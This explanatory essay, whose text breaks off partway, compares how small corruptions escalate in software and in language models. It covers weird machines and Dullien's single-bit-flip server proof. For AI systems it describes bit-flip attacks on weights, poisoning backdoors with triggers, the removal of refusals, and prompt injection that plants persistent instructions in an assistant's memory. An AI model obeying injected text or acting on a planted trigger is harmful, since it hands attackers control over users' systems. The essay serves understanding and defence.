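# Small corruptions with outsized control in neural networks and agent pipelines

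## What counts as a small corruption, and when does it amount to control?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large table of numbers set during training, and only in small part from rules a programmer wrote. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, hold billions of these numbers. Security researchers have shown that an attacker can change what such a model does by altering a few bits of the stored numbers, a few hundred training documents, or one sentence in a web page that the model processes while running.

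A write primitive is the smallest change an attacker can make to a system's state, such as one bit, one training document or one sentence of input. Escalation is the process by which a small write causes much larger effects. In ordinary programs, escalation can give the attacker full control. One altered value in memory can leave a program in a state its designer never intended, and the attacker's inputs then act as instructions to an accidental computer, which security theorists call a weird machine. A flipped bit that makes a neural network print nonsense also has a large effect, but it doesn't let the attacker choose what the network prints. The size of an effect and the degree of control therefore need separate measures.

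### Three places to write

A language model turns the tokens of its input (words or fragments of words) into lists of numbers, passes these through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The layers contain numbers called weights, which set how strongly one value counts towards another further on. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the weights of an 8-billion-weight Llama model at 16 gigabytes, which is 16 bits per weight, or 128 billion bits in total. These bits are held in a computer's memory while the model runs, and a bit-flip attack changes individual bits there.

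Training sets the values of a model's weights. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in billions or trillions of tokens of text, largely from the public web, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights to make the right token a little more likely. Fine-tuning then turns this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. It uses far less material of better quality, such as sample answers and people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that different organisations often carry out the different stages, so a company that deploys a model may know little about what went into it. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data at either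 stage and never edits the weights directly, because the developer's own training run changes them.

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, but its context window changes from one request to the next. The context window is all the text the model can draw on when it produces a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the training corpus. In the session of the coding agent Claude Code that Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates, the window has room for 200,000 tokens, and the first 4,200 are a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user never sees. Web pages, e-mails and files enter the same window when the model reads them. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to the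 lack of separate channels for data and instructions. Without separate channels, a sentence in a web page can work as a command. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction although its source has no authority to instruct it.

A language model only produces text. A tool call is text in an agreed format that requests an action, such as opening a page, sending an e-mail or running code. Separate software, the harness, carries out the action, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains that the input on the second turn contains everything from the first turn plus the tool's result. So a sentence from a web page is usually still in the context when the model produces its next tool call.

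An agent is a language model that acts through tools in this way over several steps. The harness also manages the memory that lasts between sessions, supplies passwords and other credentials, and applies any approval rules (Matsuoka, 2026, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*). In an agent pipeline, several such components run in sequence, and each one's output becomes part of the next one's input.

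### Small compared with what?

Flipped bits can be compared with the Llama model's total of 128 billion bits. The best figures for poisoned documents come from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, in which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted 250 documents, averaging 1,680 tokens each, in the pretraining text of models with up to 13 billion weights. An injected sentence might take up 30 tokens of Claude Code's simulated context window.

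| Write | Size | Out of | Share | What it changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flipped bit | 1 bit | 128 billion bits | 0.0000000008% | One running copy of the model |
| Poisoned documents | 420,000 tokens | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | Every copy of the trained model |
| Injected sentence | 30 tokens | 200,000 tokens | 0.015% | One session, unless the harness saves the text |

Going by the shares, the flipped bit is some 200,000 times smaller than the poisoned documents. The comparison means very little.

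A single bit carries almost no content, and its effect depends on where it sits. Most positions are harmless; Almalky and colleagues confirm from their own tests and earlier work that flipping bits at random does not disrupt a language model. Picking out one position among 128 billion takes about 37 yes-or-no choices, and the attacker has to get all of them right before touching the machine. A poisoned document, by contrast, carries hundreds of words of the attacker's choosing, and its exact place in the corpus matters much less. Souly and colleagues scattered theirs at random. Describing the first attack as "one bit" therefore leaves out the search, which was most of the attacker's work, while "250 documents" is a count of material the attacker had to supply.

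Shares can mislead even within one kind of write. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect was about the same, so over that range it depended on the number of documents rather than their percentage. A sentence's share of a context is even more arbitrary, since it falls as the conversation gets longer. Some windows now hold a million tokens, or about 555,000 words on Claude Opus 4.8 according to the vendor guide *Claude Context Window*. The same sentence would make up only 0.003% of such a window, but the smaller percentage alone doesn't make it less likely to work.

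The writes also last for different lengths of time. A flip in memory disappears when the operator reloads the weights from a clean file. The effects of poisoned training stay with the model, although Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one planted behaviour. An injected sentence normally disappears with the context, but Matsuoka notes that it can persist beyond the session if something copies it into memory, a configuration file or another agent's input. Sizes can be compared fairly only within one kind of write, such as one flip against fifty.

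### From damage to control

Published attacks differ in what the attacker gets, and five outcomes cover most of the range.

1. General damage: the model gets worse at everything. The attack in *SBFA* (2025) aims to degrade a model with a single flipped bit if possible, and one bit was enough to severely compromise Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, according to Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*.
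2. One wrong output: the model gives an answer of the attacker's choosing to a particular question and otherwise works much as before. In an example from Guo and colleagues, whose attack uses fewer than 50 flips, the altered model named William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States and still answered other questions correctly.
3. A lasting change of behaviour, which affects a whole class of requests. *PrisonBreak* (2024) used at most 25 flips to make models comply with harmful requests that their training had taught them to refuse.
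4. A behaviour the attacker can trigger, or backdoor. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned wrote normally until a particular phrase appeared in the input, and then produced gibberish.
5. Open-ended control, in which the attacker keeps issuing new commands. In an October 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT, which Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, describe, a web page planted instructions in the assistant's long-term memory, and these made it return again and again to an outside page for fresh orders.

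The outcomes are ordered by how much choice the attacker keeps after making the write, not by harm. A model that produces useless output in a hospital could hurt more people than a backdoor that nobody ever uses. With general damage, the attacker chooses almost nothing about the outputs. With one wrong output or a lasting change, the attacker chooses once and cannot revise the choice later. A trigger adds control over timing. Only the last outcome lets the attacker choose new actions that were not planned before the write, so only that outcome should be called "control" without qualification.

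The line between a small corruption and control is not perfectly sharp. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Anyone who knows the trigger can make a different request each time, which looks much like open-ended control, except that the attacker gets only text on their own screen.

The word "targeted" can also be confusing, because "targeted bit flips" could refer to two different kinds of attack. Almalky and colleagues use "targeted" for an attack that pushes every input towards one chosen answer, which on this scale is a lasting change of behaviour. Guo and colleagues use it for an attack that affects only selected questions, which is more precise.

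The same kind of write can also lead to different outcomes. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoned training data that spoils a model's answers to particular queries, and injected text that only stops a chatbot from using its search tool.

Open-ended control has two extra requirements, according to Brodt and colleagues. The planted instruction must survive beyond one exchange, and the application must fetch text from the internet that the attacker can change. They reviewed thirty-six incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and marked only two as reaching this stage. In a few others, an agent was made to run conventional malware, which then received the attacker's commands by conventional means.

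Control of a model's output does not by itself give control of anything else. An injected order to delete backups, for example, has no effect if the system cannot reach them. Matsuoka observes that the same malicious rule may produce only suspicious text in a chat window, fail harmlessly in a read-only sandbox, or become destructive where the harness gives the agent a command line, writable storage and cloud credentials.

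### What the attacker knows and can reach

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the target system. In Vassilev and colleagues' terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights and defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send queries. A gray-box attacker knows something in between, such as a model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues call the white-box assumptions very strong but defend them as a way to test a system against the worst case.

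Most bit-flip research assumes a white box. *SBFA* and *TFL* both give the attacker access to every weight, and *TFL* also gives access to the machine running the victim's model. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) argues that the knowledge, at least, is easy to get because so many deployed models are public downloads, so the attacker can study a private copy and needs the victim's hardware only at the end. Almalky and colleagues consider deployments where the fine-tuned weights are secret, as they might be at a hospital. They report an attack that needs only the architecture, and found that the vulnerable places in a model stay the same after fine-tuning. Both arguments depend on a public model related to the victim's, so they don't cover a closed model with an unpublished architecture. In either case, the attacker must still disturb the right memory on the right machine, which is difficult.

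According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a poisoner needs no view of the model's internals, and it is enough to know which texts the developer might use. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can edit public web pages, which earlier research had judged practical. They are more cautious about fine-tuning data, where an attacker might have to infiltrate the contractors who write it, and they say that few have studied how feasible this is. A poisoner must also act before the model exists, without knowing whether the developer will collect the poisoned documents. To use a backdoor, someone must then get the trigger into the model's input.

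Injecting a sentence requires the least access. The attacker has to control something the application will retrieve, such as a web page, document, e-mail or calendar invitation, all of which Brodt and colleagues list. Anyone who knows an e-mail address can send a message to that inbox. One doctored page can also affect every user whose assistant opens it.

Of the five outcomes, the attacker who knew nothing about the weights gained remote control of the system, while the attackers with complete knowledge of the weights got damage, a wrong answer and missing refusals. This is the opposite of what one might expect. It is probably because the context window is meant to carry instructions and the weights are not, so someone who writes in the context can use the system's ordinary interface, including its tools.

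### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended behaviour, but "attempt" can mean several things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines the published rates for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. These rates normally count the share of goals that the attacker met, and papers differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and 392 tries, this probability is 98%.

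The figure of 392 comes from a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. Their method could pick the best of 392 responses to each request, while the rival got one. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two percentages do not measure the same thing.

The measured rate also depends on the judge, the person or model that decides whether each response counts as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both truly fail half the time and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different mistakes on the two systems, the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%.

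They confine their analysis to attacks by prompt, but similar care makes sense for other kinds of corruption. The search in *SBFA* tries many candidate bits and keeps the one that does the most damage, so its result is a worst case and a poor guide to a typical fault. For backdoors, a high success rate means little unless the model also behaves normally without the trigger. In their language-switching experiments, where the trigger turns the output from English to German, Souly and colleagues therefore also report how often the model stays in English with no trigger and how often it does so with a phrase that only resembles the trigger. For the gibberish backdoor, they replace the success rate with a measure of how much less predictable the text becomes.

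## How can one changed bit take over an ordinary program?

A running program keeps ordinary data, such as names and prices, in the same memory as the addresses that determine where it looks for its next piece of data or its next instruction. If an attacker changes one of those addresses, most programs have no check that would catch it. The program then reads data or runs instructions from the wrong place, and the attacker can often steer what happens by choosing the next input.

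Hackers learned this through practice in the 1990s, years before anyone had a theory of it. The security researcher Thomas Dullien, also known as Halvar Flake, later defined what an exploit is and proved that one small program withstands a flipped bit while another that does the same job does not. Meanwhile, Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others developed language-theoretic security, or LangSec, which attributes much of the internet's insecurity to the code that handles input.

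### Borrowed code

When a program calls a function, it records a return address, which is where it should resume when the function finishes. The address sits on the stack, an area of memory that also holds the function's data. Some functions copy input into a fixed-size space without checking its length, so input that is too long can overwrite the return address, an error called a buffer overflow. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) begins its history of exploitation with a 1996 tutorial in which the hacker Aleph One used an overflow to make a program jump to code contained in the input. The paper points out that the program's own copying loop put the attacker's data in place, and its own return step transferred control to the attacker's code.

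Other hackers soon reused more of the target's code. In 1997 Solar Designer wrote an attack that supplied no code of its own. The target had already loaded the standard C library, which includes a function for starting other programs, so the attack only had to arrange data on the stack as that function expected. This got around a protection that stopped the processor from running anything on the stack. By late 2000 Tim Newsham had chained several library calls together, and Gerardo Richarte had described how to build almost any program from fragments of the target's own code.

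Attackers could also exploit the memory allocator, the code that hands out blocks of memory and takes them back. Doug Lea's allocator kept its free blocks in a linked list, in which each block holds a pointer (the address of another block). If an overflow overwrote these pointers, then the next time the allocator updated the list, it would copy four bytes chosen by the attacker to an address the attacker had also chosen. An overflow that could only spill into neighbouring memory thus became a way to write nearly anywhere in the program's memory. In 2007 Alexander Sotirov showed that an attacker could also arrange the blocks beforehand, through a careful series of ordinary requests, so that the block that overflowed sat beside one worth corrupting.

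Bratus and colleagues treat each of these borrowed behaviours as an instruction. Together the instructions make up a weird machine, and an exploit is a program for it, which the attacker writes in the form of input. On this view a working exploit is also a proof, because it demonstrates that the target can carry out a computation that its owners believed impossible. The term "weird machine" goes back to a 2009 talk by Bratus, according to the reading list *What are Weird Machines?*

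### The intended machine and the real one

By 2016, hackers had plenty of techniques but no agreed definition of an exploit, so they could not settle arguments about what attackers could do. *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (Dullien, 2016) gives an example of a claim that nobody could test: "It is just a single bit error, and hence not exploitable." *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) gave the formal answer a year later.

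It starts from finite-state machines, which have a fixed set of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the input. In a turnstile, for example, a coin changes the state from locked to unlocked, and a push changes it back. Any program on a real computer is also a finite-state machine because the computer's memory is finite, although the number of states is usually enormous.

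A programmer wants a machine that does one particular job and nothing else. Dullien calls this the intended finite-state machine, or intended machine for short, and it is free of bugs by definition. But the programmer only has a general-purpose computer, so they write a program that makes it imitate the intended machine. For this reason, Dullien describes all software as an emulator. Defining a bug requires describing the intended machine, because a bug is a departure from what the program should have done.

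At any moment, the real computer is in exactly one of three kinds of state:

- A sane state represents some state of the intended machine.
- A transitory state occurs partway through an intended step, for example when the program has written down half of a new record. It always leads to the proper sane state, whatever input arrives, and before the program produces any output.
- A weird state is everything else. It corresponds to no state of the intended machine and to no step between states.

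In symbols, Q_cpu = Q_sane ∪ Q_trans ∪ Q_weird, where Q_cpu is the set of all the computer's possible states and the three parts do not overlap.

Dullien thinks programming mistakes are probably the most common cause of weird states, but a corrupted file on a disk or a hardware fault such as Rowhammer can also put a computer in one. The definition of a weird state doesn't depend on the cause, so the same theory covers a buffer overflow and a flipped bit.

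Each input to a program selects which operation the code performs next, so from outside, a sequence of inputs works like a sequence of instructions, even though people normally think of input as data. This is harmless as long as the computer stays in sane states, because the inputs can only do what the designer allowed. In a weird state, the program usually keeps running and applies operations that the programmer designed for sane states. The result is usually another weird state, in which the attacker's next input selects the next operation.

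Dullien defines the weird machine as the computing device that arises when these operations run on weird states. Formally it is a list of seven items:

(Q_weird, q_init, Q_sane ∪ Q_trans, Σ′, Δ′, δ′, σ′)

The first item is its set of states, and the second is the weird state in which it starts. The third is the set of states where it stops because the computer is imitating the intended machine again. Σ′ and Δ′ are its possible inputs and outputs. For each input, the function δ′ gives the next state and the function σ′ gives the output.

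Nobody designed this machine, so it is awkward to program. The attacker has to discover what each instruction does, and cannot know in advance how many states the machine has or how powerful it is. In an earlier talk, Dullien (2011) noted that attackers therefore spend much of their time preparing the starting state.

Under this definition, exploitation has three steps. The attacker steers the program into a suitable sane state (setup), moves it into a weird state (instantiation), and then sends inputs that make the weird machine violate a security property of the intended machine (programming). Some academic papers advertise an attack technique by showing that it is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation. Dullien calls this a misuse of the term, since a program can run arbitrary computations for an attacker without violating a security property.

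### A server that keeps secrets

Dullien tests the definitions on a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs, each made up of a password and a secret that are both nonzero 32-bit numbers. A client sends a pair. If the password is new, the server stores the pair. If the password is already stored, the server sends back the secret stored with it and deletes the stored pair. If either number is zero or the store is full, the server returns zero.

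The security property is that nobody should be able to get a secret more easily than by guessing its password. Dullien makes this precise with a game, an approach borrowed from cryptography. The idea of two machines that duel with each other comes from Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*. The attacker first chooses a strategy and exchanges some messages with the server. The defender then stores a random password *p* and a random secret *s*, and the attacker sends more messages. If the attacker sends *n* messages in all, the server is secure when

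P(the attacker obtains *s*) ≤ *n* / 2^32

The attacker in this game is also a machine, and its outputs are the server's inputs, so Dullien calls *n* the number of the attacker's outputs. Since 2^32 is about 4.3 billion, an attacker who sends 10,000 messages should succeed at most once in about 430,000 games.

Dullien then lets the attacker intervene once. After the defender has stored the pair, the attacker may stop the server at any moment, flip any single bit in memory and let the server continue. The attacker can't change the first seven memory cells, which stand for the processor's registers, the small stores inside the processor. The attacker also can't change the server's instructions, because the toy computer keeps them apart from its data. Few real attackers are this precise, but Dullien chose a very strong attacker because a program that withstands this one also withstands weaker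 ones.

### Why the linked list fails

One version of the server keeps its pairs in a linked list. Each record has three cells, which hold the password, the secret and a pointer to the next record. One chain of pointers connects the records in use and another connects the free ones. This usually makes the server faster, because it searches only the records in use.

The attacker begins by storing and retrieving a few pairs, until one of the attacker's own records lies directly before the defender's in memory and another record points to it. The server is still in a sane state. Then the attacker flips one bit in that pointer, so that the address goes up by one. The server now reads the attacker's record one cell too late, and every number in it takes on the wrong role:

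| Cell | What the server stored there | How the server reads it after the flip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Attacker's password | Not at all |
| 2 | Attacker's secret | Password |
| 3 | Pointer to the next record | Secret |
| 4 | Defender's password | Pointer to the next record |

The attacker chose the number in cell 2 and now sends it as a password. The server finds a match and returns the "secret" from cell 3, which is only an address. The harm comes when the server deletes the record. It adds the record's cells to the free list and writes an address into the cell it treats as the pointer, which overwrites the defender's password. The attacker can predict this address, so they send it as the new password and receive the defender's secret.

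The attack takes nine messages. The first seven prepare the server, the bit flip then creates the weird machine, and the last two messages program it. The security property limits an attacker who sends nine messages to a success rate of about one in 480 million, but this attack works practically every time. The server never runs a foreign instruction or jumps to a place its programmer didn't intend.

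### Why the flat array is safe

The other version stores its password-secret pairs in consecutive cells, two per pair, and searches from the first cell every time. It has no pointers, so a flipped bit can only change a password or a secret.

Most of these bit flips lead to another sane state, with a slightly different password or secret. If the attacker knew the password of the altered password-secret pair, the flip was unnecessary, because the attacker could have retrieved the pair and stored a changed version. If the attacker did not know the password, as with the defender's pair, the altered password is just as hard to guess as the original.

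A few flips do lead to weird states. For example, two pairs can end up with the same password, which the intended machine never allows. But the two original passwords differed only in the bit that the attacker flipped, so an attacker who knows the shared password can work out what the altered one was before and could already have obtained both secrets. A flip can also leave a password with a secret of zero. The server then returns a zero to whoever sends that password, which reveals nothing, and goes back to a sane state.

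Dullien turns these cases into a proof by imitation. For every attacker who flips a bit, there is another who flips nothing and receives everything the first one does by sending some extra messages. The server always fills the first empty place in the row, so to put a changed pair in a particular place, the imitator may first have to fill up to 4,999 other places with dummy pairs and delete those pairs afterwards. This takes at most 9,998 messages, which Dullien rounds up to 10,000.

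The original security property limits the imitator, so it also limits the attacker with the flip:

P(the attacker obtains *s*) ≤ (*n* + 10,000) / 2^32

The flip therefore adds at most about one chance in 430,000. Dullien instead concludes that the flip is worth less than one bit of the secret, which would mean that it at most doubles the limit of *n* / 2^32. The imitation argument supports this only for attackers who send at least 10,000 messages. For shorter attacks, it supports only the one-in-430,000 limit on what the flip adds, which is still tiny.

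A rough calculation helps explain the difference between the two versions. Filling the flat array's 10,000 cells with random numbers would produce a valid store of 5,000 different pairs more than 99% of the time. Almost all of the array's possible contents therefore correspond to states of the intended machine, which leaves few weird states to enter. Filling the linked list with random numbers would almost never produce a valid store, because each pointer has to hold one of about 5,000 correct addresses out of more than four billion possible numbers.

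The proof covers a single flip and a single security property. An attacker can still use the flip to corrupt the defender's secret, so that the defender later gets back the wrong number, but the game doesn't count this as a win. The safe version is also usually slower, because it has to check all 5,000 places, even the empty ones, to confirm that a password is new. Dullien suggests that researchers study which other data structures can resist corruption, and how much slower they are.

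### What this means for defences

Both servers implement the same intended machine, and both could be free of programming mistakes. Dullien therefore separates two properties. In a provably correct program, the software alone can never reach a weird state. In a non-exploitable program, every weird state that a given attacker can cause leads back to harmless sane states. The linked-list server could be provably correct and still be exploitable through one flipped bit.

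Pointers seem to be the main reason one changed bit can take over a program. Dullien finds it hard to keep a program safe once one memory cell refers to another. If an attacker can make the program add and remove records, Dullien suspects that a single linked list near the flipped bit may be enough to let the attacker do anything. If so, most real programs are far past the level of complexity at which they become exploitable. Experts have often underestimated what attackers can exploit. Dullien recalls bugs in the mail server Sendmail and the web server Apache, and random bit flips from faulty hardware, all of which many specialists thought useless to attackers until someone exploited them.

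The example also shows the limits of control-flow integrity, a family of defences that check whether a program jumps only to places its programmer intended. Both servers had perfect control-flow integrity throughout. Dullien thinks attackers like to hijack a program's jumps mainly because they can then program the processor, whose instructions are documented, instead of the awkward weird machine. Preventing this makes their work harder, but they can still do substantial damage.

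Many other defences block one particular technique. Dullien compares them to banning one idiom in a programming language, since a programmer can usually find another way to write the same thing. An attacker may also need to find a workaround only once, because one that works on one version of a browser often works on the next. Dullien also doubts defences that randomly rearrange a program's memory, at least against someone who attacks the same target repeatedly.

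A better defence detects a whole class of weird states and stops the program. One example is the stack cookie, a value the program places near the return address and checks before the function returns. An overflow that runs into the return address also changes the cookie, whatever the attacker planned to do next. A stack cookie wouldn't have protected the linked-list server, however, because the altered pointer was not on the stack.

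*How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, takes a more pessimistic view. It describes exploitability as a property of the whole system, and the programmer's mistake as only one of many ways to reach the same weird machine, so fixing that mistake leaves others. The commentary introduces *Computing with Time*, in which Benjamin and colleagues describe a general-purpose weird machine inside modern processors, and counts that paper among the best evidence. It also cites older stack and heap exploits, as well as Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the way processors run instructions ahead of time to save work. Researchers have since found more than fifty families of related behaviour across modern processor designs, though specialists first took Spectre and Meltdown for oddities of one type of processor. Dullien's flat array shows that a program need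 not contain a weird machine, but that program has only 45 lines, while a browser has millions.

### Input as a language

Few attackers can flip a bit of their choice. Most put a program into a weird state by exploiting a mistake in the code that handles its input. *The Bugs We Have to Kill* (Bratus, Patterson and Shubina, 2015) therefore calls this code the first and often the only protection for the rest of the program.

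LangSec is a theory of that code. Sassaman, a doctoral student in Leuven, and Patterson, a software engineer, began to work it out in 2009. Sassaman died in July 2011, aged 31. The December 2011 issue of the magazine *;login:* included two articles from the group. One was the history of exploits by Bratus and colleagues. The other, *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, set out LangSec's principles.

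The LangSec movement treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, meaning a set of strings defined by exact rules. In this view, any program that takes input contains a recogniser, the part that decides whether an input belongs to the language, even if the programmer never thought of it that way. The recogniser is often a collection of separate checks. According to the movement's home page, *Language-theoretic Security*, checks scattered through a program do not match what its programmers assume about the data, and attackers exploit the mismatch.

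SQL injection, an attack on websites that use a database, shows the problem. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) describes a site that asks for a user number and pastes the answer into a query for that user's record. An attacker types a fragment of SQL instead of a number, and the database returns every user's record. The database is working correctly, because the finished query is valid SQL, but the site should never send that query.

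Developers often try to block such input with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Sassaman and colleagues use the Chomsky hierarchy to explain why this fails. The hierarchy ranks classes of languages by how powerful a machine is needed to recognise them. Most of the examples below are theirs.

| Class of language | Weakest machine that can recognise it | Example | Can an algorithm always tell whether two grammars define the same language? |
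| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular | Finite-state machine | Network packets of fixed length | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | Finite-state machine with a stack | The SQL grammar of the database PostgreSQL | Yes |
| Context-free in general | The same, but able to pursue several readings at once | Palindromes of even length | No |
| Context-sensitive | Machine with memory in proportion to the input | Messages that state their own length | No |
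| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine, with unlimited memory | HTML5 web pages with CSS3 style sheets | No |

A recogniser that is too weak for its language must get some inputs wrong. Regular expressions correspond to the first row. They can't keep track of arbitrarily deep nested brackets, which SQL allows. Sassaman and colleagues instead recommend defining the small part of SQL that the site needs and using a standard tool to generate a recogniser for it.

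In the last row, recognition becomes undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every input. The best-known example is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. An input language that can express arbitrary programs creates this problem for the code that checks input. Sassaman and colleagues write that it makes validation hopeless, which is a little too broad, because checking whether a text is a well-formed program is usually easy. But no general method can predict from the text what the program will do when it runs, and a security check often depends on that.

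Bratus and colleagues illustrate the point with an old e-mail hoax. When e-mail was plain text, a warning circulated claiming that a message called "Good Times" harmed the computer of anyone who read it. Experts laughed, because plain text could not do that. A few years later, the input language became more powerful when e-mail programs began to run code inside messages, and the same experts had to advise people not to open mail from strangers.

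### When two programs read the same message differently

The last column of the table matters whenever one program checks a message and another acts on it. If their recognisers differ at all, an attacker may find a message that the first accepts as harmless and the second interprets differently. An algorithm can determine whether two grammars define the same language if the languages are deterministic context-free, but no such algorithm exists for context-free languages in general (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, 2011), so testing can never fully rule out a difference.

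Dan Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman found serious differences in how programs read the certificates that prove a website's identity to a browser, when a certificate contains several site names instead of the usual one. The software library OpenSSL looked only at the first name. Internet Explorer also accepted two of the later ones, and Firefox could be led to accept any site name. An authority that checked only the first name could therefore issue a certificate to the owner of an unimportant site, who could then pose as a bank.

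Sassaman and colleagues draw two principles from such cases. The first is that an input language should be as simple as its job allows, and its recogniser no more powerful than necessary, because an attacker who takes over the recogniser can use whatever computing power it has. They call computational power a privilege, which designers should grant as sparingly as any other. The second is that programs which exchange messages must interpret them identically, so designers should keep the messages to a class of languages for which someone can check that they do.

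LangSec also requires a program to check the syntax of a whole message before acting on any part of it, according to slides from a 2015 keynote at the security conference Troopers. Otherwise, the program may already have changed its own state by the time it reaches the part that should have made it reject the message.

This advice conflicts with a famous rule of internet engineering. Jon Postel, who wrote the specification for one of the internet's basic protocols, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. The rule helped early networks work together. But every program that tolerates faulty messages does so in its own way, and attackers can exploit the differences. Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, blame misreadings of the rule more than the rule itself.

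Sassaman and colleagues concede that a perfect recogniser would not make a system unexploitable, and Dullien's server shows why. Its input language is very simple, since each message is a pair of 32-bit numbers. All nine messages in the attack on the linked list are valid, so a perfect recogniser would accept them. LangSec helps prevent weird states that arise from malformed input, but it doesn't help once a flipped bit has caused one. The outcome then depends on how the program arranges its data.

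### Disagreement over the term

Dullien credits the LangSec researchers with contributing greatly to the theory of exploits, but complains in the later paper that they use "weird machine" informally, with a vague definition and meanings that vary slightly between texts. The complaint is fair, as two articles from December 2011 show. One describes the weird machine as a collection of bugs and ordinary features in the target that an attacker can use. The other also describes it as a concise account of the transitions between unintended states. By Dullien's definition, a weird machine exists only once the computer has entered a weird state, so misusing a feature is not enough. The looser sense has remained popular, and *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026), which applies the idea to AI workflow platforms, defines the term as the computational model that an attacker actually exploits.

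Paykin and colleagues object to Dullien's definition because the intended machine exists only in the programmer's head, and programmers rarely think in terms of states. Their own definition starts from the source code, which the programmer writes in a language such as C or Java and a compiler translates into instructions for the processor. An attack counts as an exploit if it makes the translated program behave in a way that no environment could have produced under the rules of the source language. The weird machine is the set of all such behaviours.

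This definition replaces a mental standard with a written one, but its usefulness depends on the source language's rules. An attack that makes a C program print its own secret password may not count as an exploit, because C has no rule that protects the password and a harmless-looking program could have printed the same text. Running out of memory, however, can count as one if the source language assumes unlimited memory. Dullien's approach gives the more natural answer in both cases, provided someone has first written down what the program is supposed to protect.

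## Why can a single flipped bit ruin a model with billions of weights?

A table of weights is more like Dullien's safe server than the unsafe one. No weight holds an address, and nearly every pattern of bits in a weight is a valid number, so a flip can't send the program to the wrong place in memory. Most flips do very little to the model, but a few ruin it, partly because flipping one bit can change a weight enormously, and partly because a handful of weights influence almost every later calculation.

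### From one bit to a large number

Many models store each weight in a 16-bit floating-point format, which works like scientific notation. In the format FP16, one bit gives the sign, five bits give an exponent and ten give a fraction. The value of an ordinary number is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction / 1024)

*SBFA* uses the number 0.5 as an example. Its stored exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary, and its fraction is 0. Flipping the first exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, which turns 0.5 into 2^15, or 32,768. Flipping a different exponent bit shrinks 0.5 to about 0.002, which is nearly the same as deleting the weight. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the lowest bit of the fraction barely changes the number, giving 0.500488.

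BF16, the format *SBFA* used for most of its experiments, has eight exponent bits, while FP16 has five. The flip that gives 32,768 in FP16 gives about 1.7 × 10^38 in BF16, close to the largest number the format can hold. Later calculations tend to overflow, and the program may stop with an error, which an operator would notice.

To save memory, operators often convert weights to 8-bit integers that share a scale, a step called quantisation. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) set the scale so that the largest weight in a table becomes 127. An integer has no exponent, and the highest bit here is worth 128, so a flip can change a weight by at most about the size of the table's largest weight.

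| Flipped bit | 0.5 in FP16 | 0.5 as an 8-bit integer, if the largest weight is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.504 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 | No such bit |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | −0.504 |
| Lowest bit | 0.500488 | 0.512 |

Storing weights as integers therefore prevents the largest jumps, but a weight can still do great damage without taking an unusual value. *SBFA* allows only flips that keep a weight between the smallest and largest values already in its layer, which rules out the jump to 32,768, and the attack still ruins models.

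### Which weights matter

Training supplies a way to measure a weight's influence. The loss is a number that says how badly the model predicts the right tokens, and the gradient says how fast the loss rises or falls as one weight changes. For a small change Δw in a weight w,

change in loss ≈ (∂L/∂w) × Δw

A flip is dangerous when the gradient and the change to the weight are both large. *SBFA* ranks weights by the size of the gradient times the largest change that one flip could make while keeping the weight within the layer's normal range. This formula is reliable only for small changes, and many flips cause large ones, so *SBFA* uses the ranking only to pick candidates and then measures the damage from each one directly.

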